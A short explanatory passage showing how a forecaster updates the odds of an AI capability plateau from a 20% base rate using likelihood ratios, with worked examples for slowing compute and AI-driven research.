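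A forecaster can take starting odds from a base rate and then adjust them using evidence about mechanisms. Suppose the starting chance of a capability plateau is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If growth in computing power slowed sharply, and such a slowdown were twice as likely in a world heading for a plateau as in one that was not, the odds would double to 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. If AI instead began doing much of its own research, and that were half as likely in a world heading for a plateau as in one that was not, the odds would fall from 1 to 4 to 1 to 8, a probability of 11%.

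Those factors of two are guesses, and a careless forecaster could choose factors that justify any conclusion, but writing them down lets a critic see which guess is responsible. For example, a forecaster who lowers the probability of a plateau from 20% to 2% is claiming evidence that is about 12 times as likely without a plateau ahead as with one. People who say "this time is different" don't usually claim evidence that strong.
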